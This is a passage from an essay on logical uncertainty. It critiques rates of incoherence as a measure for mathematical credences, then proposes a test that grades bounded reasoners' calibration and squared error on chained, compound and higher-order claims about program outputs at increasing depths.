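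Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, propose using rates of incoherence as a guide to uncertainty about logic and mathematics. But every settled mathematical claim has a fixed truth value, so the rate for a credence in it is the credence's distance from the truth, which nobody can calculate without resolving the claim. For example, if f(7) is 3, a credence of 0.4 in "f(7) is even" has a rate of incoherence of 0.4. A bounded reasoner could use a weaker measure that counts only the losses an opponent could guarantee from logical relations the reasoner has already found. This would reveal careless combinations of credences, but a reasoner could score perfectly on it and still be badly wrong about f.

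### A test graded by depth

Measuring how accuracy changes with depth requires nested claims with known answers. The following design is an original, untested proposal.

The tester generates programs that would take the reasoner 10 million steps to run, and runs them all to the end in advance. The reasoner receives their source code, a claim about them and a budget of 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 steps, after which it must state a credence. The claims have depths of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32.

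- For chained claims, each program's output is the next one's input. Some chains use programs that keep all their possible inputs distinct, so that the first value matters throughout. Others use programs that merge many inputs into one, so that early values fade.
- For compound claims, the tester nests "and", "or" and "not" over program outputs. In half of them, two parts share a disguised piece of code, which tests whether the reasoner notices hidden dependence.
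- For higher-order claims, the first layer is "a copy of you with ten times your budget will give this claim a credence above 0.5". Each further layer makes the same statement about the claim one layer down. No claim refers to itself, and the tester finds the answer by running the copy.

The tester keeps the share of true claims at 40% for every depth so that scores are comparable across depths. Each combination of kind, depth and budget needs about 1,000 claims built from new programs, or 54,000 in all. With 1,000 claims, the margin of error on a frequency near 40% is about 3 percentage points.

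The test has two scores. *Calibration* compares stated credences with frequencies, so about 70% of the claims given a credence of 0.7 should be true. The other score is the average squared difference between each credence and the claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose the reasoner can separate the claims into a group that is true 70% of the time and a larger group that is true 20% of the time.

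| Credences stated | Calibrated? | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 for every claim | yes | 0.24 |
| 0.7 for the first group, 0.2 for the second | yes | 0.18 |
| 0.9 for the first group, 0.05 for the second | no | 0.21 |

Calibration alone does not distinguish the first reasoner from the second, but squared error does, and it also penalises the third reasoner's overconfidence. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane recall in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence* that de Finetti derived the same notion of coherence from squared error as from betting. For example, credences of 0.6 in both A and "not A" have a total squared error of 0.52 whichever is true, while credences of 0.5 in each have a total of 0.50.

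A reasoner would pass if it stayed calibrated at every depth and its squared error fell as its budget grew. Its error may rise with depth but, apart from sampling noise, should never exceed 0.24, because a reasoner that can't make progress on a claim can always answer 0.4. Designers could adjust their methods using claims of depth 8 or less, while the tester kept the deeper claims and some of the program generators secret. Otherwise a method could pass by memorising patterns in one generator's output, much as a program can pass the original Benford test by always answering 0.301.

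The test could include counterpossible questions only if they specify which result to replace, because other counterpossible questions have no agreed answers. It leaves out claims with unbounded quantifiers. Good average scores would not limit the error on any single claim. The tester must run every program to the end, so the test can't cover computations too long for anyone to finish. The Benford test covers them, but only by assuming that their answers look random.
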